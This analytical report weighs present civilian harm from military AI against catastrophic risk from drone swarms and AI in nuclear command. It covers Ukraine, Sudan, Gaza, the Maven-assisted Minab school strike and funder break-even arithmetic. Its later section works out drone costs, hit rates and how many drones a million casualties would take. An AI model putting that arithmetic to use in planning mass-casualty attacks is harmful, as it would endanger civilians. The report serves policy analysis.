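# Setting Priorities Between Catastrophic Military AI Risks and Present Humanitarian Harm

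## The two kinds of harm and the dispute over which comes first

Military artificial intelligence (AI) covers the software that armed forces use for jobs ranging from planning supplies to choosing targets. Some uses already contribute to deaths in current wars, and others might make a nuclear war more likely. A foundation or ministry with limited money therefore has to choose between funding work on autonomous weapons and targeting software, which kill people now, and funding work on AI in nuclear command and fast-moving crises, where the deaths are so far hypothetical but could run into the millions.

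The two kinds of work also take place in different forums. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have spent more than a decade on talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Those who worry about nuclear escalation mainly want to reach the few governments that have nuclear weapons.

### What armed forces use AI for

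An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes how these weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. If the reading matches a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

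This definition does not require AI. Landmines meet it, as do the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. A drone whose remote operator chooses every target does not meet it, as Anews explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC also excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target already set for them.

These exclusions make victims hard to count. *What happens when war gets automated?*, an article by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, mentions early reports of a Ukrainian drone that locks on to Russian soldiers' faces and then fires. Whether that drone is an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person picked out the soldier first, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much humans did in a given attack.

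According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. This account carries some weight because the ICRC is campaigning for stricter law and has no reason to play down the danger. But it describes general practice in October 2025, and the ICRC expects the limits to weaken as armies bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and buy more "loitering" munitions, which wait over an area until they find something to attack.

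AI decision support is software that proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who formally decides. It is one of the most widespread military applications of AI, according to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*. It combines satellite images, sensor data, social media posts and phone signals, and armies want it largely for speed. But its users are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and stress makes this bias stronger. An officer who has to judge whether an attack is lawful may end up simply approving what the software recommends. The ICRC does not consider the software inherently bad, since it could also alert troops to nearby civilians or help them choose a weapon that harms fewer of them.

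Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Its first stage is early warning, the detection of an attack while the missiles are still in flight. In the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly named two main dangers of using AI in these systems. AI could reduce human oversight and shorten the time for a response, especially near the decision to launch. It could also produce false or misleading outputs, through malfunction, intrusion or bias, and so contribute to a launch that no one intended or authorised. The Assembly cited no incident of either kind. In *AI in military decision-making* (2025), Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University, nevertheless describes this as the most serious long-term risk in the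 field.

Autonomous weapons bear mainly on present harm, while AI in early warning and nuclear command bears almost entirely on catastrophic risk. Decision support bears on both. It affects who is killed now in a city under bombardment, and the same gain in speed can feed escalation between nuclear powers, meaning an intended or unintended rise in a conflict's intensity or scope. The ICRC makes the point about speed and escalation in general terms, and Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* extends the concern about rubber-stamping to early warning and nuclear command.

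Much military AI has no direct bearing on either kind of harm. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most applications to be in areas such as logistics and training. The paper adds that even these might contribute indirectly to a disaster.

### Where a catastrophe begins

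Maas and his co-authors also supply the most usable definition of the larger harm. They define a global catastrophe as an event, or a set of directly linked events, that kills at least one million people in several regions of the world within a few years at most. They call any such threshold contestable, and chose theirs from within a range that Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic had given earlier. In that range, a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million would, even if it spared some region entirely.

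The exact death threshold hardly matters for most subjects in this literature, because the disasters in question would kill hundreds of millions. Maas and colleagues needed one because a war involving military AI could plausibly kill between hundreds of thousands and a few million people. Their definition requires deaths in more than one region, so it excludes a war that killed two million people in a single region. It also excludes a toll that reached a million only over several decades, which is how harm from everyday battlefield use would be more likely to accumulate.

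The threshold only sorts events into classes. Falling below it does not make a war with 900,000 dead a minor matter, and a calculation that multiplies deaths by probabilities can include such a war regardless of its class.

### Who puts which harm first

The clearest case for starting with catastrophe is *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (May 2022), by Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge. The summary, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", meaning that they make other disasters more likely. On this view, they speed up decisions, invite automation bias, add complexity that leads to accidents, and draw rivals into a race. All this could weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis.

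Ruhl therefore advised donors to concentrate on strategic risks and on the states most likely to build and use the weapons, even if this means talks between only two governments. He favoured research and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, notifications or declarations, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. He also held that the largest organisations neglect strategic risks and that a treaty ban is not the most tractable remedy, but both claims need separate evidence.

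Four years later Matt Lerner, who heads research at Founders Pledge, looked back at the report in an article that drew much more of its evidence from the present. It cites drones in Ukraine, AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the pace of American operations in Iran, and Lerner is most troubled that cheap automated killing may spread beyond the battlefield. The grants he describes still fund unofficial talks between Chinese and American representatives and work on controlling nuclear escalation. He evidently reads the present wars as a warning about where things are heading, and they have not changed his view of what donors should fund.

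The humanitarian organisations start with the people affected by armed conflict. The ICRC, which has a mandate from states under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist those people, calls autonomous weapons "an immediate cause of humanitarian concern". It asks states to look first at the uses of military AI that pose the greatest risks to them. In its submission to the Secretary-General, the ICRC explains that it examines a weapon's effects, or the foreseeable effects of a new one, and then raises its concerns. Ruhl asked where a marginal donation would do the most good, whereas the ICRC asks what its mandate and the law require, so they can reach different answers without either being mistaken.

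The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot predict, prohibit those that target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, asks for much the same rules, with human control as the criterion. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president repeated the call for binding rules in August 2026, as JURIST reported in *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). In November, states meeting in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument, and did not decide whether it will be binding. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), and pointed to the 163 states that had asked for negotiations.

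Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, disputes that these are two separate problems. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, addressed readers who saw autonomous weapons as a distraction from larger dangers. He argued that the weapons could themselves lead to catastrophe, because cheap anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction and because autonomous weapons of all types make wars easier to start and harder to contain. His institute has campaigned for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons that target people, which is also a central demand of Stop Killer Robots, but its underlying concern is much closer to Ruhl's. Maas and his co-authors only partly agree with Aguirre. They judged swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term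 and thought the link between AI and nuclear weapons considerably more dangerous.

Kyle Bogosian, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that autonomous weapons are bad on balance. One of his arguments weighs deaths per war against the frequency of wars. Suppose half of those who die in a typical war are civilians. If machines replaced every soldier, the other half of the deaths would disappear, and wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If civilians made up three quarters of the dead, wars would have to become more than a third more frequent. Bogosian thinks even that increase is unlikely, and concludes that campaigning against the weapons is not worth the effort.

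The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an automated war kills as many civilians as an ordinary one and that none of the additional wars turns nuclear. Aguirre and Ruhl dispute the second assumption. Bogosian himself expects autonomous weapons to make escalation somewhat worse, though he sees offsetting effects, since a government that has lost only machines has less reason to retaliate. He would rather people focus on who controls such weapons in a domestic power struggle.

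The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, by contrast, opposes every military use of AI. In its UN submission, *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report*, Acheson (2025) calls prohibition the only responsible path. Much of the submission concerns present harm, including Israel's use of AI targeting systems in Gaza, but Acheson also argues that machines lower the threshold for war, which would lead to more killing of every kind. On this view, a donor doesn't need to rank the two harms, because a single prohibition would address both. This is less useful to a donor who thinks a total prohibition is unachievable.

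These camps overlap more than their first priorities suggest. On 12 November 2026, a few days before the Geneva conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots issued a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In it, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch referred to the "existential dangers" of autonomous weapons, and Carolyn Horn of Amnesty warned of "devastating consequences for humanity". Neither explained how the weapons could cause a disaster on that scale. The specific risks in the statement are unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared priorities. The ICRC (2026) is more specific and lists the danger of conflict escalation alongside the risk to civilians and combatants.

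Policy bodies have begun to take up both subjects at once. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, governments long discussed military AI mainly in terms of autonomous weapons but have paid more attention to its other uses since 2023. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain wants to bar AI both from selecting and engaging targets by itself and from nuclear decision-making, according to HCSS, a research centre in The Hague. A commission can put both prohibitions in one document with little extra work, but a funder who wants to work on both problems has to split the money between them.

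### The quantities a comparison needs

The first quantity is the number of people that autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting now kill and injure. A raw count would overstate AI's role, since armies without these tools would have kept fighting with other tools. A comparison should therefore use the counterfactual harm, which is the harm that occurs with military AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it. The number of counterfactual deaths per year, *H*, could be negative if Bogosian is right.

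The next two quantities are the number of people a nuclear war would kill, *N*, and the baseline risk, which is the probability of such a war over a stated period before adding any effect of AI. The AI contribution follows, and is the change in that probability that military AI causes. It too can be positive or negative. The baseline has to come before the AI contribution because writers often express the effect of AI as a proportion, and a 10% increase in a very small risk adds much less to the probability of war than a 10% increase in a large one.

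Expected deaths are the number an event would kill multiplied by its probability. If military AI raises the yearly probability of nuclear war by *d*, it adds *d* × *N* expected deaths a year. The break-even value is the *d* at which this equals the present toll:

*d* = *H* / *N*

To use invented round numbers, if present harm causes 1,000 deaths a year that would not otherwise occur and a war would kill 100 million people, the break-even probability of the war is one in 100,000 per year. The catastrophe weighs more only above that probability. This assumes that expected deaths are the right measure, which many people deny on moral grounds.

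Agreement on the size of each harm would not be enough to set a budget. A funder also has to judge tractability, or how much of a problem an additional unit of effort removes, from the record of treaties, dialogues and similar measures. The funder has to assess neglectedness last, because measuring how little effort and money a problem receives relative to its size requires knowing the size first.

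## Counting the people harmed by military AI now

No organisation publishes a yearly count of people killed by military AI, so anyone who needs the counterfactual toll *H* has to estimate it from other figures. This means choosing a class of system, finding casualty counts for the places where armies use it, establishing whether the system contributed to those deaths, and subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway.

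If the count includes only systems that select their own victims, public evidence shows few deaths apart from those caused by mines, which contain no AI. A broader count, such as one covering all drones, includes thousands of deaths, many of them caused by aircraft that a person steered onto the target.

Casualty monitors can usually establish who died, where, and from what type of weapon. They rarely learn how the attacker picked the target, because armies keep that information secret. Even if armies released it, people could still disagree about the software's role, since it may have contributed anything from one layer of a map to the whole target list. There is also no direct evidence of how many people would have died without AI, because nobody can observe the same war fought without it.

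Deaths in AI-assisted operations are therefore a different total from deaths caused by AI. The first total includes everyone who died in an attack that software helped to plan, and it may be far larger than *H*.

### Drones in Ukraine and Sudan

Ukraine has some of the best civilian casualty records of any current war. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission there verified 2,514 civilians killed and 12,142 injured in 2025 (UN Ukraine, 2026). Its figures for the first ten months of 2026 were already higher, at 2,957 killed and 17,218 injured (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

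Short-range drones cause a growing part of this harm. In Ukraine, they killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). In the first half of 2026, they killed 418, more than in the first three years of the war, and injured 2,437, according to The Straits Times' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). In July, they killed 111 and injured 710, the highest monthly toll from these drones so far, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026).

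This evidence documents harm from drones, which is not the same as harm from AI. Many of the drones near the front are first-person-view models, flown by a pilot who watches video from an onboard camera and chooses whom to attack. Long-range drones generally fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they also fall outside the ICRC's definition. Excluding them lowers the total considerably. In October 2026, long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of civilian casualties, compared with 19% for short-range drones and 18% for glide bombs, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026).

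These figures may include harm from some drones that select their own targets. However, the reported targets of the face-tracking drone that Founders Pledge mentioned were Russian soldiers, and the UN mission counts only civilians. This is a large omission because front-line drones mainly target soldiers. The mission also lacks access to Russia and the occupied territories. According to Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026), Russian authorities reported at least 90 dead in the occupied areas and 59 in Russia in October, while the mission could confirm only 12 deaths in the occupied areas.

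Drones kill more civilians than any other weapon in Sudan's war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The UN Human Rights Office verified at least 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In the first half of the year, the office documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on healthcare facilities. It counts only deaths it could confirm and expects the real toll to be considerably higher.

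NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* (2026) cites an older figure from the conflict-monitoring group ACLED of at least 2,670 deaths in 2025. That figure includes fighters, so comparing it with the UN count would wrongly suggest that drone deaths fell in 2026.

Neither count identifies a strike in which software chose the target. According to Radio Generation's *Sudan drone strikes kill 1,630 civilians as UN counts 2,230 deaths* (2026), the UN report treats repeated attacks on the same civilian sites as a sign that the warring parties care little for the people there. If so, commanders' decisions and the supply of cheap aircraft from abroad mostly caused these deaths. A perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons might then save almost none of these people, while limits on drone exports might save many.

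### Target lists in Gaza

Critics of AI targeting cite Gaza more than any other case, and the harm there is also the hardest to count. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) describes three Israeli systems. Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" deal with individuals, and "Where's Daddy?" relates to the alleged practice of waiting to attack people until they had gone home. Habsora analyses satellite images and structural data to propose buildings as targets, which allegedly included residential towers, universities and banks.

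This account is second-hand and rests on unnamed intelligence sources. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify people as militants, and has described its software as an aid to analysts. Israel's use of software to help produce targets is reasonably well established. Claims about how much officers checked before they approved a strike, and about how many people died in strikes that began with a software proposal, remain allegations.

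Gaza's health ministry has put the war's dead in the tens of thousands. Its count does not separate fighters from civilians or sort the deaths by how the army found the target. To estimate how many of these deaths would not have happened without targeting software, an investigator would need to know how many people died in strikes on targets the software generated, and how many of those targets human analysts would have found in time. If the software mainly sped up work on people and buildings that the army already meant to attack, it changed when many people died but added few deaths. If it let the army attack thousands of minor suspects whom the army would never have had the staff to trace, a large share of the deaths in those strikes would not have happened without the software.

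Attacking people at home would be a human policy in either case, although software might have made it practical on a large scale. Because the war killed so many people, even a modest share of its deaths attributed to software could exceed the toll everywhere else. In a war with 50,000 deaths, for instance, a 5% share would be 2,500, more than the verified civilian deaths from drones in Sudan over ten months of 2026. No published evidence justifies 5% or any other percentage.

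### AI-supported planning in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 7 April, the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), an independent Iranian rights group, had documented 3,636 deaths, including 1,701 civilians, according to Military Times' *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (2026). Amnesty International USA cites official Iranian figures of 2,362 civilians killed and more than 32,314 injured over the same weeks. Truthout's *Nearly 1,300 Schools, 210 Health Centers Damaged in Iran* cites a UN figure of over 3,400 civilian deaths by the end of June.

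Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) quotes an Iranian official who gives a much higher number, but Press TV is state media, and the figure combines two wars. Even the two counts that cover the same weeks differ by 661 civilians, several times the toll of the deadliest single strike linked to AI.

American officials confirm that they used AI in this campaign. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it then proposes targets, the unit best placed to attack each one and the munition to use. The system included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which helped rank targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting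 push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Claude also helped draft legal justifications for striking them. The White House says US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, insists that humans always make the final decision to fire. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it still unclear how the military was using Maven. Under a loose definition of an AI-assisted operation, every death from an American strike in the campaign would count. The published totals also include deaths from Israeli strikes, so they do not show even how many people American strikes killed.

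### The school in Minab

One strike has received enough scrutiny to show how difficult the third and fourth steps are. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and names all of them. It found that 123 were children, none older than 13, and that the strike injured at least 95 other people. Iranian state media had reported 168 dead, and the local prosecutor later revised this to 156. Airwars looks for independent sources before it accepts names from an official list. With enough work, the number of dead in a single incident can be fairly certain.

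The cause is much less certain. Early reports blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, and Klare cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was probably not at fault. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation anonymously gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

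By their account, the site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it that way. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a separate system that did not feed into the database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated information, but it did not. Work on target lists now took several minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had also cut the regional command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

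Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that UN investigators concluded the United States acted recklessly in failing to verify the target. The investigators described intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, which Pentagon officials did not mention in their account. Washington rejects the UN findings.

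The children might have died even if the Pentagon had not had Maven. The database entry would still have been wrong, the Revolutionary Guard's navy would still have been high on the list of enemies, and the civilian-harm team would have been just as small. But planners wanted more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, and without software they might have had to drop some sites or look at each one for longer. The number of deaths in this strike that would not have happened without Maven could be zero or 157, and the public evidence does not settle which is closer. On 23 October the Pentagon's report was still unpublished and AI's role unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

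Much of the public argument about the Minab strike has been about whether an AI system mistook a school for a base. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers this question too narrow, because it treats the software as a separate source of error rather than as one part of a larger system of people, databases and procedures. That seems right about Minab, but it makes the count harder. Several failures may each have been necessary for the strike, so the same 157 deaths could be attributed to any of them. A count could also include deaths in which AI may have played no part. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* observes that people now blame AI for disasters even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

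### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 21 April 2026 General Francis Donovan, the head of US Southern Command, established its first Autonomous Warfare Command. Southern Command is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean. CSIS's *Autonomy and Affordable Mass in Latin America and the Caribbean* says the new command's job is to use autonomous, semi-autonomous and uncrewed systems against drug cartels and what the US government calls narcoterrorist networks, and to help after large natural disasters. U.S. Southern Command's announcement, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), describes planned operations from the seafloor to space.

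The new command has not added to the casualty count so far, and not all of its described work is autonomous or warfare, since it includes remotely piloted aircraft and disaster relief. Still, it gives autonomous systems a permanent organization with its own staff and mission. DefenseScoop's *Southcom creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone prowess* (2026) connects the command with efforts to stop drug trafficking at sea, which differ from the use against military objects that the ICRC described as typical. A smuggler's boat can look much like a fishing boat, so if the command ever lets machines select targets there, civilians would be at greater risk than they are from a ship's missile defences.

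Decision support is spreading faster. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

### Wars with and without AI

The case that military AI saves lives rests mainly on precision. Chatham House lists better awareness of the situation, faster sharing of information and better-informed decisions among the potential benefits, and an officer with a clearer picture should kill fewer people by mistake. Critics reply that the same tools allow many more attacks. Both effects fit into one expression:

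*H* = *s*₁*c*₁ − *s*₀*c*₀

Here *s* is the number of strikes and *c* is the average number of deaths per strike, with AI (1) and without it (0). If software doubles the number of strikes, deaths per strike must halve just to keep total deaths unchanged.

There is a little evidence that *c* could fall. After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. This is an anonymous claim about a commercial product, but it is plausible because software can be good at comparing a stale database entry with a contradictory note elsewhere. Such checks are needed even when missiles are accurate. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that UN experts concluded the school building was the intended point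 of impact, so the weapons apparently hit what their users had aimed at.

The evidence that *s* rises is stronger, though much of it comes from people with a commercial interest. An opinion article by Rudaw cites a report that Maven went from processing fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added language models. At 100 a day, planners would have prepared at most 3,800 targets in 38 days, but US forces struck 13,000. Taken literally, this would mean that about 70% of the strikes depended on AI. That is almost certainly too high, because the Pentagon could have assigned more analysts or prepared lists months in advance. Analysts prepared a long list without AI for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although Palantir's chief technology officer, quoted in the same article, says that 50 to 100 of them needed six months to target a thousand sites.

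Speed also affects *c*, because people who have less time per target tend to check less. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, shares the ICRC's worry about automation bias. The most useful evidence on this bias would compare the share of proposed targets that officers reject with the share that later turned out to be wrong. Without those figures, the claim that a human makes every final decision is little help in estimating how many mistakes humans catch.

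Short-range drones have probably added to civilian harm in Ukraine as well as replacing other weapons. An army without them would fire more artillery, which also kills civilians, but casualties from drones have risen without a matching fall in casualties from other weapons. Total civilian casualties grew by 37% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and short-range drones account for a little under half of the increase. These drones are cheap piloted aircraft, and the extra harm from giving them autonomy is still unknown.

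Soldiers' lives belong in the calculation too, because a funder who counts only civilian deaths will miss both the soldiers AI might spare and those it helps to kill. Remote and autonomous machines keep some soldiers out of danger, and Bogosian's estimate of lives saved depends on machines replacing soldiers altogether. The Iran war is a poor test of this. The United States reported only 18 military deaths, but it fought largely with aircraft and missiles, which would have kept its losses low with or without AI. More than half of the dead in HRANA's count were people it did not list as civilians.

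AI's largest possible effect is on the decision to go to war. If it makes force look quick and easy, as Acheson and others fear, it could lead governments into wars they would otherwise have avoided, and AI would have helped cause every death in those wars. Trump's stated reasons for attacking Iran included its nuclear programme, its support for armed groups abroad and the hope that Iranians would overthrow their government, none of which depends on AI. Confidence in a fast campaign might still have influenced his decision, but there is no public evidence that it did.

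### Harms that a death count misses

Short-range drones in Ukraine injured almost six civilians for every one they killed in the first half of 2026. A funder could include injuries by counting each one as a fraction of a death. If that fraction were one tenth, the toll for those six months would rise from 418 to about 660. The right fraction depends on how serious the injuries are, but the published total counts a scratch the same as a lost leg.

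Casualty tables omit the fear of drone attacks, which affects far more people than the attacks kill or injure. UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) takes its title from the experience of civilians under these attacks, and authorities have hung anti-drone nets across roads near the Ukrainian front. People who are never hit may still stop driving to a clinic or working in a field. In Sudan, strikes on markets have disrupted access to food, and drones have hit sites where displaced people were sheltering. Some of this harm leads to deaths from hunger or untreated illness, which monitors of violent deaths will not record. The same attribution problem applies to these harms, however, since people displaced by a piloted drone are not victims of AI.

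Loss of accountability comes closer to being a harm specific to AI. After Minab, military staff could say they had expected the software to detect bad data, while Palantir could say the government was responsible for that data. Two people familiar with the contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms. Bereaved families may then find that no person or company accepts the blame. But AI is only part of the reason. The Pentagon has chosen not to publish its report. It also denies responsibility for a strike the same day on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, which UN experts say killed 22 civilians, and AI has hardly featured in that dispute. Governments avoided responsibility for bombings long before they had targeting software. It would be reasonable to count the cases in which confusion over the software's role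 prevented an investigation or a remedy, and Minab may become one.

Many opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a machine's decision to kill someone violates that person's dignity, because nobody has considered the victim as a human being. The formula for *H* doesn't capture this harm. If a machine kills someone whom a soldier would have killed anyway, counterfactual deaths don't rise, but on this view the victim still suffers a distinct wrong. A count of this harm should therefore use the gross number of people whom machines selected, including soldiers. The confirmed number is very small on a strict reading of "selected", but a looser reading would include anyone whom an officer approved for attack by simply accepting the software's proposal, which could be a very large group in Gaza. Whether such a wrong can outweigh a difference in the number of lives lost is a separate moral question.

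### A yearly figure

The table lists the civilian deaths that a broad count might include. The yearly figures for Ukraine and Sudan are extrapolated from the months on record, assuming the rest of 2026 is similar. The figures for Iran are totals for the periods shown, because the fighting there was too uneven to extrapolate.

| Setting | Documented civilian deaths | Figure for one year | Evidence that AI selected or proposed targets |
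|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, short-range drones | 529, January to July 2026 | about 900 | Many have human pilots; use of autonomy unverified |
| Sudan, all drones | over 1,630, January to October 2026 | about 2,000 | None in the UN figures |
| Iran, US and Israeli attacks | 1,701 by 7 April (HRANA); over 3,400 by the end of June (UN) | 1,700 to 3,400 | Confirmed for US planning; effect on deaths unknown |
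| Gaza | No count by method of targeting | none | Software reportedly produced target lists; its effect on deaths is disputed |

The first three rows add up to roughly 4,600 to 6,300 civilian deaths a year in which AI could conceivably have played a part. Using this range as a count of deaths that AI caused would be a serious error, because more than half of the lower total comes from drones for which there is no good evidence of AI targeting.

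The evidence does not support a range for annual counterfactual deaths (*H*), or even establish whether the number is above zero. A funder who needs a number can try different shares of the upper total. If AI were responsible for 1% of those deaths, *H* would be about 60 a year, and at 50% it would be a little over 3,000. Both are test values, and the casualty records do not show which is more likely. Reliable figures for Gaza or for soldiers could make the upper value much higher, while good evidence for the precision argument could make *H* negative.

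## Which scenarios could kill millions, and how likely nuclear war already is

Military AI could contribute to millions of deaths in two ways: swarms of autonomous weapons might kill people directly, or AI might help to bring about a nuclear war. If swarms could kill on that scale without nuclear weapons, a ban on autonomous weapons would reduce both present harm and catastrophic risk, and funders would face much less of a trade-off between the two. If they can't, most of the catastrophic risk comes from nuclear war, a danger decades older than military AI.

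### Whether drone swarms could kill a million people

Aguirre's argument starts with a hypothetical microdrone made from a tiny aircraft, a bullet and smartphone parts, which factories might produce for $100 each. If half of these drones killed someone, the hardware would cost $200 per death. He doubled this to $400 to allow for delivery, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He thought enough drones for such an attack might fit in a 40-foot shipping container. He would class them as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army.

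By the same arithmetic, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, which many governments could afford.

Maas and colleagues doubt both the price advantage and the supply. A state that already has nuclear weapons has a cheaper way to destroy a city. They cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 bomb and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead, and a single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people. These prices leave out the billions that a nuclear programme costs before it produces a bomb. Maas and colleagues accept that a government without such a programme might find drones cheaper and would not need hard-to-get fissile material. They think swarms might look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so".

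Their doubt about supply now looks outdated. They relied on a 2019 forecast that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Ukraine alone made 800,000 military drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* that the country's armed forces expected to have received 3 million first-person-view drones by the end of that year.

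The Ukrainian government wants more than 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units*), while independent analysts cited in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* expect 5 or 6 million. Ukraine's General Staff believes that Russia plans to make over 7 million first-person-view drones this year (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones*), but an army at war has reasons to overstate its enemy's output. Many of these drones need a pilot, but an industry that makes four million drones a year could presumably make two million autonomous ones if a government ordered them.

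Killing with drones has also become cheap. In 2026, Founders Pledge cited a figure of about $1,000 per Russian soldier killed as a sign that Aguirre's $400 was close. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has claimed similar figures. He put the equipment cost at $878 (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*) and later gave an average of $918 over a year.

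Other Ukrainian estimates of the cost of killing a Russian soldier are higher. Euromaidan Press's *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000* reports an average of $3,032 from the Defence Ministry's software for tracking the cost of strikes, and a brigade's chief of staff quoted by dev.ua said up to $5,000. Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* reported figures from another commander in 2024 that implied about $20,000. These numbers are poor evidence of a trend because they come from different units that probably count costs differently. The most favourable ones come from a commander describing his own force.

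Ukrainian data also allow a rough check on Aguirre's assumption that half the drones would succeed. In *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025, including nearly 240,000 on soldiers, whom it counts as killed or critically wounded. Dividing these figures by 3 million first-person-view drones gives about 27 hits and 8 human casualties per 100 drones. Both rates are approximate, since other types of drone made some of the hits and units may not have used all 3 million. Units also have a reason to overstate their hits, because the ministry rewards each confirmed strike with points they can exchange for equipment.

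Aguirre doubles the price of his $100 drone to cover delivery. At 8 casualties per 100 drones, that comes to $2,500 per casualty, and a million casualties would take about 12.5 million drones. A surprise attack on a crowd could have a much higher success rate, because many Ukrainian pilots were aiming at vehicles or other equipment, and soldiers disperse, dig in and jam radio signals.

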